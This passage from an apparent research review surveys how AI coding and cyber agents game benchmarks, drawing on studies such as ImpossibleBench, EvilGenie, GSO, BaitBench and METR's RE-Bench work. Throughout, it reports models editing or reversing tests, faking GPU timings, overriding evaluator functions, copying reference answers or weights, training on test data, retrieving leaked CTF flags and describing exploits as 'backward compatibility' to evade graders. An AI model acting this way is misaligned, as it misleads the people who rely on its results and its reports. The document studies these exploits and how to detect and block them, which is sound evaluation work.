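The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* describes several of these runs in full. In one, GPT-5 had to add a customisable error code to Django, a web framework, but the tests required the code to equal two different strings at once. GPT-5 implemented the feature correctly, noticed the contradiction, acknowledged that it must not modify the tests and submitted its honest work, which scored zero. After five failed attempts, it wrapped the error code in an object that equals any string, and passed. In another run, Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug, worked out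 that the failing test was illogical, reversed the test's assertion and reported the change.

Model graders had trouble spotting such cases in large codebases. They flagged 86–89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Opus 4.1 avoided detection in one case by describing behaviour that contradicted the task as "backward compatibility". A study of ordinary SWE-bench runs that relied on a similar grader could miss half of the exploits.

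#### What changed the rate

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini then varied the set-up while keeping the models and the source tasks the same.

| Change | Tasks | Effect on exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | SWE-bench | Success rate falls to near zero |
| Make the tests read-only | SWE-bench | Editing no longer works, but the other methods still do |
| Allow repeated submissions with feedback | SWE-bench, conflicting | Average rises from 33% to 38% |
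| Use a looser prompt | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 rises from 54% to 66%, Opus 4.1 from 50% to 55% |
| Use a looser prompt | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | GPT-5 rises from 1% and o3 from 33%, both to over 85% |
| Let the agent stop and call for a human | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Opus 4.1 changes much less |

The test-access comparisons keep the task the same and change only the agent's access to the test files, so they isolate the effect of one feature of the checker. Making the tests read-only reduced exploits most for models such as Opus 4.1 that cheat mainly by editing tests. It also preserved honest performance on the original tasks, which fell when the tests were hidden.

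The near-zero rate with hidden tests results largely from the design of these tasks. An agent has almost no way of producing a false expected value it can't see, so hiding the tests removes nearly every way to pass. On an ordinary benchmark with thin tests, a weak or hollow solution can still pass tests the agent never saw, as wrong patches on SWE-bench do. The near-zero rate also doesn't show that agents became less willing to cheat, because it counts only successful attempts.

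Repeated submissions are also a feature of the checker, because they determine how often the agent gets feedback. Honest passes on the original SWE-bench tasks rose too, from 80% to 83%, so feedback helped agents with both honest and dishonest solutions.

The prompt and the option to stop affect the agent's choice without changing the checker. The loosest prompt asked the agent to "pass all tests", which makes exploiting them look partly like following instructions. However, that phrase can't be the main cause, because a prompt without it also produced rates above 85%. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if the tests were inconsistent and not to tailor its code to them. In the default set-up, an agent that stopped got its honest work back with a failure message, as GPT-5 did with the error code, and had to continue. Some of GPT-5's 54% exploit rate therefore reflects a set-up in which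 it could not follow the instruction to stop.

The gap between the two source benchmarks is the hardest to explain. The main LiveCodeBench runs gave the model no tools, so it couldn't edit the test file, while the SWE-bench runs gave it a command line and an editor. Tools explain only part of the gap for GPT-5, whose exploit rate on LiveCodeBench stays close to zero even with them. The benchmarks also differ in prompt wording, codebase size and how easily an exploit can pass for ordinary maintenance, and ImpossibleBench doesn't vary these one at a time.

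Newer models give a cleaner comparison. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the LiveCodeBench tasks with tools and three submissions. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of the 90 one-off tasks (43%) and none of the 90 conflicting ones. The model, prompt and underlying problems were the same, so the difference comes from the content of the tests. Every pass used a special case, and a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory assertions. GPT-5's rates under the loose prompts show that other methods can, but Sonnet 5.5 didn't use them successfully. The 21.7% that Ghosh reports for Sonnet 5.5 overall averages two very different rates. Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 5.6% of the one-off tasks, and Haiku 5.5 only 3.3%.

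### EvilGenie: solvable problems with the tests in plain view

ImpossibleBench does not show how often models exploit tests when they could solve the task. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) addressed this with 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which have an honest solution. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a blank solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, all of which it could read and edit. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

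The researchers looked for exploits by running the held-out tests, checking whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and having language models judge the final solution. Human reviewers then examined the flagged cases but only spot-checked the rest, so the rates might not include exploits that all three methods missed.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning the checker rejected some valid answers or a test case broke the problem's rules. In one problem, the solution must output any pair of numbers with a certain property. One input has infinitely many valid pairs, but the checker accepts only (20250126, 1), which looks like a date. The researchers reported these nine separately.

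| | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest correct solutions, 145 clear problems | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Exploits, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solutions, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Exploits, 9 ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |

On the clear problems, these rates amount to one, three and one exploits. In the first four, the models hard-coded answers to particular test cases. In the fifth, Gemini edited the test script, removing a time limit, although its solution was correct anyway. Gemini also deleted the test files in five runs after passing, apparently to tidy up, and the researchers didn't count this as an exploit.

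A heuristic solution uses some real method but doesn't solve the problem in general. Claude Code wrote one that computed the answer properly for small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones, because 0 was usually right. Gabor and colleagues class such solutions as misaligned but not as reward hacking. Counting them would have raised Claude Code's reward hacking rate from 2.1% to 22.8%, so the definition of an exploit affects the rate more here than the choice of agent does.

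In a second round, the researchers gave seven models the same open-source scaffold. Sonnet 3.7 had a notably high exploit rate on clear problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than Sonnet 3.7 on ambiguous ones. GPT-5's rates were similar in this scaffold and in OpenAI's Codex, so its low rate on clear problems doesn't seem to depend on Codex.

#### What the held-out tests added

The three commercial agents produced 14 submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were exploits, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an edge case.

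The held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristics, which passed every test because the test cases were poorly distributed and the held-out ones came from the same pool. Two of Claude Code's three exploits on clear problems failed even the visible tests because it had hardcoded answers for only a few of them. A study that examined only passing runs would have missed both.

The held-out tests therefore added little to what the language model judges could detect. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and caught every confirmed exploit. It did worse on the ambiguous problems, partly because the judges couldn't see the test cases. Code written to match a wrong test looks like an ordinary bug to a reader who can't see the test.

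The held-out tests did better as part of the checker. None of the hard-coded answers to clear problems passed them. This matters more for a benchmark's score, because a designer who wants accurate scores needs exploits to fail but doesn't necessarily need to identify them.

### Tests that are wrong

The ambiguous problems in EvilGenie have tests that accept only one arbitrary answer, so they reject other correct solutions. Adding more tests can fix a suite that is too thin to catch wrong solutions, but it doesn't correct a wrong test and may introduce new ones.

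In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of flawed tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) states that the tests reject functionally correct solutions, though secondary accounts disagree about which way they err. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full 500. The audit didn't examine the other 362.

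In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the task description doesn't mention. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses a different function name fails. In 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour outside the description. One task description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other flaws.

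The audit can't show how many tests on SWE-bench Verified are too lenient, because it looked at the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with. Lenient tests rarely reject a model's patch, so tasks with them were unlikely to be in that group. UTBoost found wrong patches that had passed, which shows that the benchmark also has lenient tests.

OpenAI's other reason was that the models' training data had included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't in the task description, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about it from the release notes of a later Django version. Such tasks are unintentionally similar to those in ImpossibleBench, because passing one suggests that the model had information beyond the description.

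#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The next day Jonathan Gabor, the first author of EvilGenie, published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. The audit reports that the most common problem was lenient tests. One task requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Gabor guesses that the benchmark's makers collected any code change that touched a test, even if the programmers had only adjusted old tests to fit a new format. In another task, a correct solution fails because the tests require "is not one of" to give the same result as "is one of", a bug that the project later fixed.

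In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 27.4%, and engineers who examined the suspicious tasks put the figure at 34.1%. The faults include tests that are too strict or too lenient and prompts that omit or contradict what the tests require. Lenient tests were the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks according to the automated review and 9.4% according to the engineers.

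Gabor and OpenAI therefore disagree about which fault is more common, possibly because they chose tasks differently. Gabor sampled at random, while OpenAI first filtered tasks using evidence that included models' failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal a test that rejects good work. They may also have used different thresholds for calling a test lenient.

Models must be passing some of the broken tasks if OpenAI's figures are right. The best pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3%. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Lenient tests account for at most 4.1 points of that, so at least 3.6 points must come from tasks with other faults, mostly tests that require something the prompt omits or contradicts. The same calculation with the engineers' figures gives 5 points. A capable model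 can sometimes infer an unstated detail from the surrounding code. It can also remember the fix or copy it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluator Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories.

#### How rejecting honest work could invite exploits

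An agent that has solved a task correctly but still sees a failing test can't easily tell whether its code or the test is wrong. It reads the test to find out, and also learns what output would pass. If it concludes that no honest change will help, it can pass only by tailoring the program to the test, editing the test or finding the expected answer somewhere. A wrong test therefore makes the agent more likely to notice a loophole and leaves it no honest way to pass.

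EvilGenie offers some support for this account. With the same folder and tools, Codex exploited one of the 145 clear problems (0.7%) and four of the nine ambiguous ones. Nine problems is a small sample, but even the low end of the 95% interval (about 19% to 73%) is far above 0.7%. Some of these exploits are also easy to excuse, because an agent that solves the problem and then writes in the one arbitrary answer the checker accepts has arguably done what the user asked.

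Exploit rates may also depend on what is wrong with the task. With tools, GPT-5's exploit rate was about 0% on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks and 44% on EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, and Sonnet 4's was about 5% and 33%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to write in an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is false. Some of the difference could also come from the prompts, since ImpossibleBench's instructed models to stop when they found a flawed test.

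On SWE-bench the agent normally can't see the scoring tests, so a wrong test doesn't push it to cheat during the run. A wrong test can still raise the exploit rate among passing runs by making honest passes rarer. Suppose an agent copies a published fix in 1% of its runs on every task. On a sound task where it also succeeds honestly in 80% of runs, copied fixes make up 1.2% of its passes. On a task whose tests require a function name the agent can't guess, honest success might fall to 2%, and copied fixes would make up a third of its passes.

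## Tasks scored on speed or model quality

A measured score can be a run time, a speedup over a reference program or a model's error on test data. The checker still has to confirm that the output is correct.

An exploit on a pass-or-fail task can earn at most one pass, but a measured score often has no such limit. Suppose ten agents try to speed up the same program. Nine honestly make it 2 times as fast, and the tenth makes the timer record a speedup of 1,000 times. The average speedup is then about 102. If the checker had tested only whether the program ran twice as fast, the exploit would have raised the pass rate from 90% to 100%.

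When a score has no upper limit, an agent with a good honest solution can still gain from an exploit. But absurdly high scores are easy to notice. METR found some of o3's exploits by inspecting abnormally high scores, which doesn't work on tasks where the maximum score is 1.

Hardware limits can provide a ceiling for speed. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task, based on the arithmetic required and the data the chip has to move. If T is the measured time, B the time of an already optimised baseline and H the hardware limit, then

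score = (B − H) / ((T − H) + (B − H))

With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a submission that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 50 scores 1. A recorded time of 10 would score 5, which should be impossible, so the benchmark flags any time below the limit for investigation. A time below the limit doesn't prove there was an exploit, because the limit is calculated without using the values in the data, and an honest program can sometimes save work when values repeat. The check also misses exploits that fake a believable time.

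### Fooling the timer and finding the reference answer

Many speed benchmarks use GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. The main processor sends work to the chip and continues without waiting, so the checker must make the processor wait for the chip to finish before stopping the timer. Suppose a kernel takes 10 milliseconds to run and sending it to the chip takes 0.01. If the submission disables the wait, the timer records 0.01 milliseconds, an apparent thousandfold speedup. The output can still be correct, because the chip may finish before the checker compares the results.

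Submissions can interfere like this when they run in the same process as the checker. Python code can replace other functions in its process and inspect the variables of the functions that called it. o3 used both techniques to disable the wait and find the stored reference answer on the kernel task described earlier. In another run that METR published, o3 returned a nearly empty object and redefined comparison so that the object counted as equal to the right answer. On a programming-contest task, it replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reports success.

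A reference answer can also leak through memory. On KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel tasks, a submission could request a block of memory, write nothing to it and return it as its output. The block sometimes still held the reference program's correct output. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 publicly reported ways to exploit KernelBench. Eleven attack the timing or the correctness check, three rely on statistical properties of the test inputs, and one relies on redundant steps in the reference calculation.

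Some of these exploits first appeared during training on KernelBench. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that learned to put its work on an extra queue that the timer didn't monitor. The model in *Kevin* (2025) copied the reference program into its submission, or included it as a fallback in case its own kernel failed. Copying doesn't make the program faster, but it earns credit for a correct answer.

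Lin and colleagues found similar exploits when they had agents write fast solutions to 235 tasks. They flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking. An agent may submit many times in one run, so the share of runs flagged could differ. Each new group of agents received the accepted solutions from earlier rounds, so any exploit that escaped detection could have spread.

Some agents computed a result during the correctness check, stored it and returned the stored copy during the timed repetitions. In one case, the agent recorded a sequence of chip operations to replay during timing. The first pass computed the right output, but the recording had missed the kernel, so the replays did nothing, a mistake an honest programmer could also make. Lower numerical precision is another borderline case, which Lin and colleagues allow if the results stay within tight tolerances and the input and output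 formats match.

Their checker gives each repetition fresh copies of the inputs, verifies that nobody has replaced the timing functions and bans extra queues, which also rules out some legitimate optimisations. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers kernels for another type of AI chip, states as a principle that the evaluator must control the whole measurement path. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts the kernel inside a complete AI model and times the model from a separate process, where the kernel can't reach the clock. Any work the kernel hides or skips then delays the model or corrupts its output.

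### GSO: telling an optimisation from a trick

GSO (Global Software Optimization) has more than 100 tasks from ten codebases in which agents try to speed up real software. Each attempt is scored pass or fail, and to pass it must satisfy the correctness tests and achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speedup.

In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) added an exploit detector. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and written criteria for what counts as gaming the benchmark. GPT-5 judges each patch several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. These checks help with false alarms but can't show how many exploits the detector misses.

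| Exploits counted | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| All, including those the correctness tests reject | 30% on average |
| Those that pass the correctness tests | 18% on average, up to 30% for o3 |
| Those that also reach 95% of the expert's speedup | 1–5% |

Most of the exploits that passed the correctness tests didn't make the program fast enough to earn credit. But a speed threshold wouldn't stop an agent that controls the timer, because the agent can fake any speedup.

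Even the small remainder affected the rankings. Penalising exploits moved o3 from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. On a benchmark of about 100 tasks, a rate of 1–5% is one to five tasks, so the models' scores must have been close. GSO's leaderboard now has a column for the adjusted scores. In December 2025 its maintainers released logs and transcripts, which let others check the verdicts.

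Four of the cases that Shetty and Jain describe show what the detector has to distinguish. The clearest is o3's attempt to speed up NumPy, a numerical library. o3 added a file that Python runs on startup, and this file made the benchmark load a different copy of NumPy that o3 had modified. The timer measured that copy, and the code o3 was supposed to improve never ran.

Gemini sped up Pydantic, a data-validation library, by deleting a feature. Creating a Pydantic model required a slow search for the code that had requested it. The developers suggested a faster way to find that code, but Gemini removed the registration step that used the result. The tests still passed, although users could no longer save certain objects to disk.

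Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a library that can fetch rows of data much faster if their numbers are consecutive. The expert's patch checks every number, while Sonnet's checks only the first, middle and last. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, Sonnet's patch treats them as consecutive and returns row 3 instead of row 7. Its partial check resembles the heuristic solutions in EvilGenie, which Gabor and colleagues didn't count as reward hacking.

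GPT-5's change to NumPy's exponential function is the most debatable. GPT-5 replaced the public function with a lookup in a table of stored answers for half-precision numbers. Programmers often use lookup tables legitimately, and this one covers all 65,536 possible inputs in that format. Shetty and Jain object that the patch speeds up only the narrow case the tests exercise and discards the function's other normal behaviour. The expert had made the underlying operation faster everywhere.

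In three of these cases, the patch gains speed by dropping something users need but the tests don't check. A reviewer has to know the software to notice this, which is probably why the detector is given an expert's solution.

### Scores for model quality

A checker that measures the quality of a trained model can give a misleading score even if it runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot access. This happens if the agent has used the test data or a pattern that exists only in it.

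In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model, ten hours on one graphics chip and internet access, and asked them to raise the model's score on a public benchmark. The rules banned training on the benchmark's test data and submitting a different model. A model grader still found 23 cases of contamination among five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Opus once copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model that someone else had trained.

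Some contamination may have been accidental. One benchmark keeps its test questions in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on that file, apparently without recognising the test questions.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted a shortcut in the data of each of three prediction tasks. In the first, many rows come from the same source, such as one user or device, and the value to predict is

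y = β·x + b + noise

where x is a list of 50 features, β·x is a pattern that an honest model can learn, and b is an offset specific to the source. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can average a source's known values and recover b. The held-out test data contains only new sources, for which this doesn't work.

| Task | Shortcut | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
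| Shared sources | Look up values from the same source | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Copy the value of an almost identical training row | 72.5% |
| Random labels | Fit the public test labels, since there is nothing to learn | 16.3% |

Model graders classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did record experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

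The definition of an exploit probably raises the first two rates. The graders counted any submission that depended on the shortcut, even if the agent found it through ordinary optimisation. Looking up a known user's past values is a standard technique when the same users will appear again, and half the prompts didn't warn against it. The definition lowers the third rate. Agents often broke a rule by reading the public test labels to compare candidate models, but the graders ignored this unless it affected the final submission.

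Scoring a task on a measured quantity doesn't always lead to exploits. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues tried a task in which agents improve the training of a small language model from scratch. They saw no clear exploits from any of five agents, even after setting unattainable targets. They attribute this partly to strict instructions to follow a scientific process, and partly to the fact that agents always had another small, legitimate change to try.

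### A 43-fold gap between two test suites

METR's 2025 study is the best-known comparison between measured scores and other kinds of checker. An early version of o3 tried an exploit in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a software suite with many pass-or-fail tasks and scores that never exceed 1. It tried exploits more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench's open-ended tasks.

The task that o3 exploited in every run was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, explains that a faster program scores better as long as the trained model's weights stay close to those of a reference model, so an agent can copy the reference weights and skip the training. The replication found this kind of exploit in all ten of its o3 runs.

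METR paid its human testers for high scores but knows of only one who used an exploit like those the models used, though humans had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

METR suggested three possible reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which may have made loopholes easier to find and put the idea of exploiting them in its context. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different scaffolds for the two suites.

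METR also used different methods to detect exploits on the two benchmarks. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs for human review. On RE-Bench, reviewers started with abnormally high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had revealed exploits. Reading every run turned up many failed attempts that the scores alone would have missed. When METR compared the two screening methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model caught four of five known exploits and the search for high scores caught three. Detection could explain the whole gap between o3's exploit rates on the two benchmarks only if the language model had missed about 98% of the exploits on HCAST. Even if it had missed half, o3's rate on RE-Bench would still be more than 20 times its rate on HCAST.

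The scaffold is also an unlikely cause. When Prasad and colleagues reran two models in a shared scaffold, GPT-5.4's exploit rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. The replication also used a different version of RE-Bench than METR did and still found exploits in every run.

Difficulty probably explains some of the variation in exploit rates. On BaitBench, larger datasets make the honest pattern easier to learn, and the exploit rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. But that difference is less than a factor of two, and the rate didn't fall on the task with shared sources.

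#### Does seeing the scoring code matter?

Visible scoring code can't explain a high exploit rate by itself. EvilGenie's agents could read and edit the script that ran their tests, but they exploited only about 1% of the clear problems. BaitBench's agents could read the scoring program on every task, and their rates ranged from 16% to 83%.

Hiding the scoring material doesn't guarantee a low exploit rate either. Rogero cites a 2026 METR report in which Opus 4.6 attempted exploits in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The model tried several elaborate ways to steal the grading material from the testing software.

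Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested a related feature, whether agents could alter the scoring program. Two kinds of agent, each running on two weak language models, worked on three machine-learning tasks. Agents tampered with the scoring program successfully in half of the runs when their edits counted, and in none when a clean external copy computed the score. The result shows that locking the scorer works, but it provides little evidence about visibility, because the agents could read the scoring program in both conditions. The rate of exactly half may also reflect the set-up, since it would occur if one kind of agent always edited the scorer and the other never did.

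None of these studies compares results with the same scoring code visible and hidden while keeping everything else fixed, so the effect of visibility remains unmeasured. o3's exploits were concentrated in a few RE-Bench tasks, which suggests that individual loopholes mattered a great deal. Copying the reference weights, for example, is easy, passes the correctness check perfectly and scores far better than honest work could. Seeing the scoring code probably helped o3 notice this loophole.

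### Asking the model not to cheat

METR also tested whether o3 had misunderstood the fine-tuning task. METR added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to exploit the checker.

| Added instruction | Runs with a planned exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
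| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, which could easily be chance. A plain request may have a modest effect, but it left most of the exploits in place. o3 eventually exploited the task in every full run, but the baseline here is 80% because METR counted only plans in the first response.

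In the replication, telling o3 that it could not copy the reference model made no difference. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced exploits from ten of ten runs to three of ten. The author suggests that o3 saw the task as a competition and so responded to a competition rule. When the author rewrote the prompt as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to exploiting the checker. The warning's effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from ten runs on one task.

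BaitBench tested a warning on a larger scale by adding a rule against relying on leaked or duplicated data. The average exploit rate fell from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Agents often mentioned the shortcut they were using but did not always describe it as a problem. DeepSeek called it a successful strategy in 77.9% of its exploits and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its exploits but still submitted the results.

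## Cyber tasks checked by a secret string or an effect on a system

Cybersecurity benchmarks test whether an agent can break into software or a network. Most of their checkers look either for a flag, a secret string that the agent should be able to read only after breaking in, or for an effect that the break-in should cause. Neither kind of checker normally examines the attack itself. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that most of these benchmarks grade the outcome because attacks are open-ended.

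### Guessing a flag

Cybench has 40 challenges from four hacking competitions for humans. Its checker gives 1 for the exact flag and 0 for anything else. A competition flag usually has a fixed prefix, such as "HTB" for flags from the company Hack The Box, followed by a secret part. Knowing the prefix doesn't help the agent guess the secret part. If there are N equally likely secret parts and the agent makes g different guesses, its chance of success is g/N.

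If the secret part is 16 random letters and digits, each character has 62 possible values (26 small letters, 26 capitals and 10 digits), so N is 62¹⁶, or about 4.8 × 10²⁸. An agent that made a billion guesses a second for a year would have less than one chance in a trillion of guessing it.

Competition flags are often readable phrases, which are easier to guess than random strings. Four words from a list of 2,000 common ones can form 1.6 × 10¹³ phrases. If an agent can use the challenge's title and files to narrow each word to 20 candidates, only 160,000 phrases remain. Organisers often write some letters as digits, such as "3" for "e". If each of six letters may or may not be swapped, the number of possible flags rises 64-fold, to about 10 million.

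| Secret part of the flag | Possibilities | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random letters and digits | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Four words from a list of 2,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1 in 16 billion |
| Four words, 20 candidates each, six letters possibly swapped | 10.2 million | 1 in 10,240 |
| Four words, 20 candidates each | 160,000 | 1 in 160 |
| Two words, 20 candidates each | 400 | certain |

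The odds also depend on how many guesses the checker accepts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes cyber runs in which an attempt ended only when the agent submitted the right flag or used up its text allowance, so a wrong guess used very little of what the agent had. The checker must not reveal how close a guess is, either. If it reported how many leading characters were right, an agent could work out the 16-character flag one character at a time, in at most 16 × 62 = 992 guesses.

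Agents often try to guess the flag but almost never succeed. CAISI searched Cybench transcripts from 14 models and found that every model had tried to guess the flag on at least one task, usually by combining words and clues from the prompt. Some models guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of 1,056 flags that six newer models recovered on four benchmarks, and classed one as a lucky guess.

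### Looking up a flag

A longer or more random flag is harder to guess, but an agent can still look it up. After a competition, participants publish write-ups that explain their solutions and often include the flag. Cybench's flags are the same in every run, so a published flag still works. The prefix helps the agent find the flag in a long text. In one of CAISI's transcripts, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for "HTB" and submitted the string it found. *CTFusion* (2026) lists similar cases in which agents fetched solutions from public code repositories and from a website that collects write-ups.

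*CTFusion* proposes testing agents on challenges from live competitions, before anyone has published a solution. According to Milner and colleagues' summary, agents solved 14.4% of the challenges on an older, fixed benchmark but only 6.3% in live competitions. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. The live challenges may have been harder, so copying doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap between the fixed and live results.

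Designers can also generate a new flag for each run, which makes published copies useless. In the second version of CVE-Bench, for example, the containers generate secrets at run time from a seed, a starting value that the evaluator can set. The seed has to change between runs and stay hidden from the agent, or the secrets are effectively fixed again.

| What the agent does | Fixed flag | New random flag for each run |
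|---|---|---|
| Copies the flag from a write-up | Works | Fails |
| Recalls the flag from training data | Works | Fails |
| Follows the steps in a write-up | Works | Works |
| Reads the flag from an exposed file | Works | Works |
| Guesses a phrase | Occasionally works | Practically impossible |

Adding a new flag is easy when the flag is a file on a server, but it takes more work when the flag is hidden inside a compiled program or an encrypted message, because the designer has to rebuild the puzzle each time.

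### Flags without an attack

Milner and colleagues' results suggest that generating new flags would solve only a small part of the problem. They ran the six models on 240 challenges and traced each recovered flag through the transcript. An executed attack preceded 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, the model had worked out the answer in its reasoning without running anything, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The other 16.2%, or 171 flags, had neither an executed attack nor an accepted derivation.

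In 151 of those 171 cases, the flag appeared in the output of a command before the agent carried out any attack. Only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source. New flags would have prevented those 17 cases and the lucky guess, but few, if any, of the others.

Two of the 17 cases began with a broken environment. On one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program but could not reach the site that hosted it. It called the challenge "well-known" and produced the right flag from memory. On a Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 could not find the website it was supposed to attack, so it read the solution in the organisers' public repository. Neither agent could have solved its task honestly. Agents in the coding studies faced a similar problem when their correct work failed a faulty test.

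The 151 exposed flags are harder to interpret. In some challenges, finding a string inside a file is close to the intended solution, so an agent that reads it immediately may have done nothing wrong. Security researchers who rejudged a sample without seeing the original verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had occurred and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial challenges even a human can't always tell an attack from a shortcut. Exposure also depended on what the agent did, since only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models.

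The share of recovered flags that were unsupported ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small benchmark, to 31.0% on Cybench. This gap is large mainly because honest successes are rarer on Cybench, which leaves fewer recovered flags in the denominator. The typical model recovered the flag in 86% of its CTFTiny runs but only 36% of its Cybench runs. As a share of all runs, unsupported flags come to roughly 7% on CTFTiny and 11% on Cybench, which reduces the difference from 3.6-fold to about 1.5-fold.

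### One effect, many causes

A state check tests a system after the attack for an effect that indicates what the agent did. The check is reliable only if the effect is unlikely to have any cause other than the intended one.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 critical flaws in real web applications. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of software flaws. An agent attacks a copy of the application and passes if it achieves any of eight goals, such as taking the site offline, creating a certain file, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. In one version of each task the agent receives a short description of the flaw, and in the other it has to find a flaw itself.

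Accepting eight goals means that valid attacks the designers didn't anticipate can still pass. But each added goal is another effect that something other than a valid attack could cause.

| Goal | What the original checker looked for | Another way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Take the site offline | The main page does not respond | Flood the server with data |
| Log in as the administrator | A new administrator login | On two tasks, fail to log in |
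| Make the site contact a forbidden server | The server has received a request | Send the request directly |
| Read the database through timed queries | A pause command in the database log | Include a pause command that never runs |

Other effects are much stronger evidence. One goal requires the agent to upload the contents of a hidden database table, which it can hardly do without reading the table, so this check works almost like a flag.

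Sometimes an agent breaks in through a different flaw from the one the task was meant to test. On a task about a payroll system, an agent called AutoGPT ignored the page with the catalogued flaw and got in through an easier one in the login form. A real attacker would do the same, and the task instructions allowed any successful attack on the site, but the pass is poor evidence that AutoGPT could have exploited the harder flaw. AutoGPT scored higher without descriptions of the flaws than with them, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its finding easier flaws.

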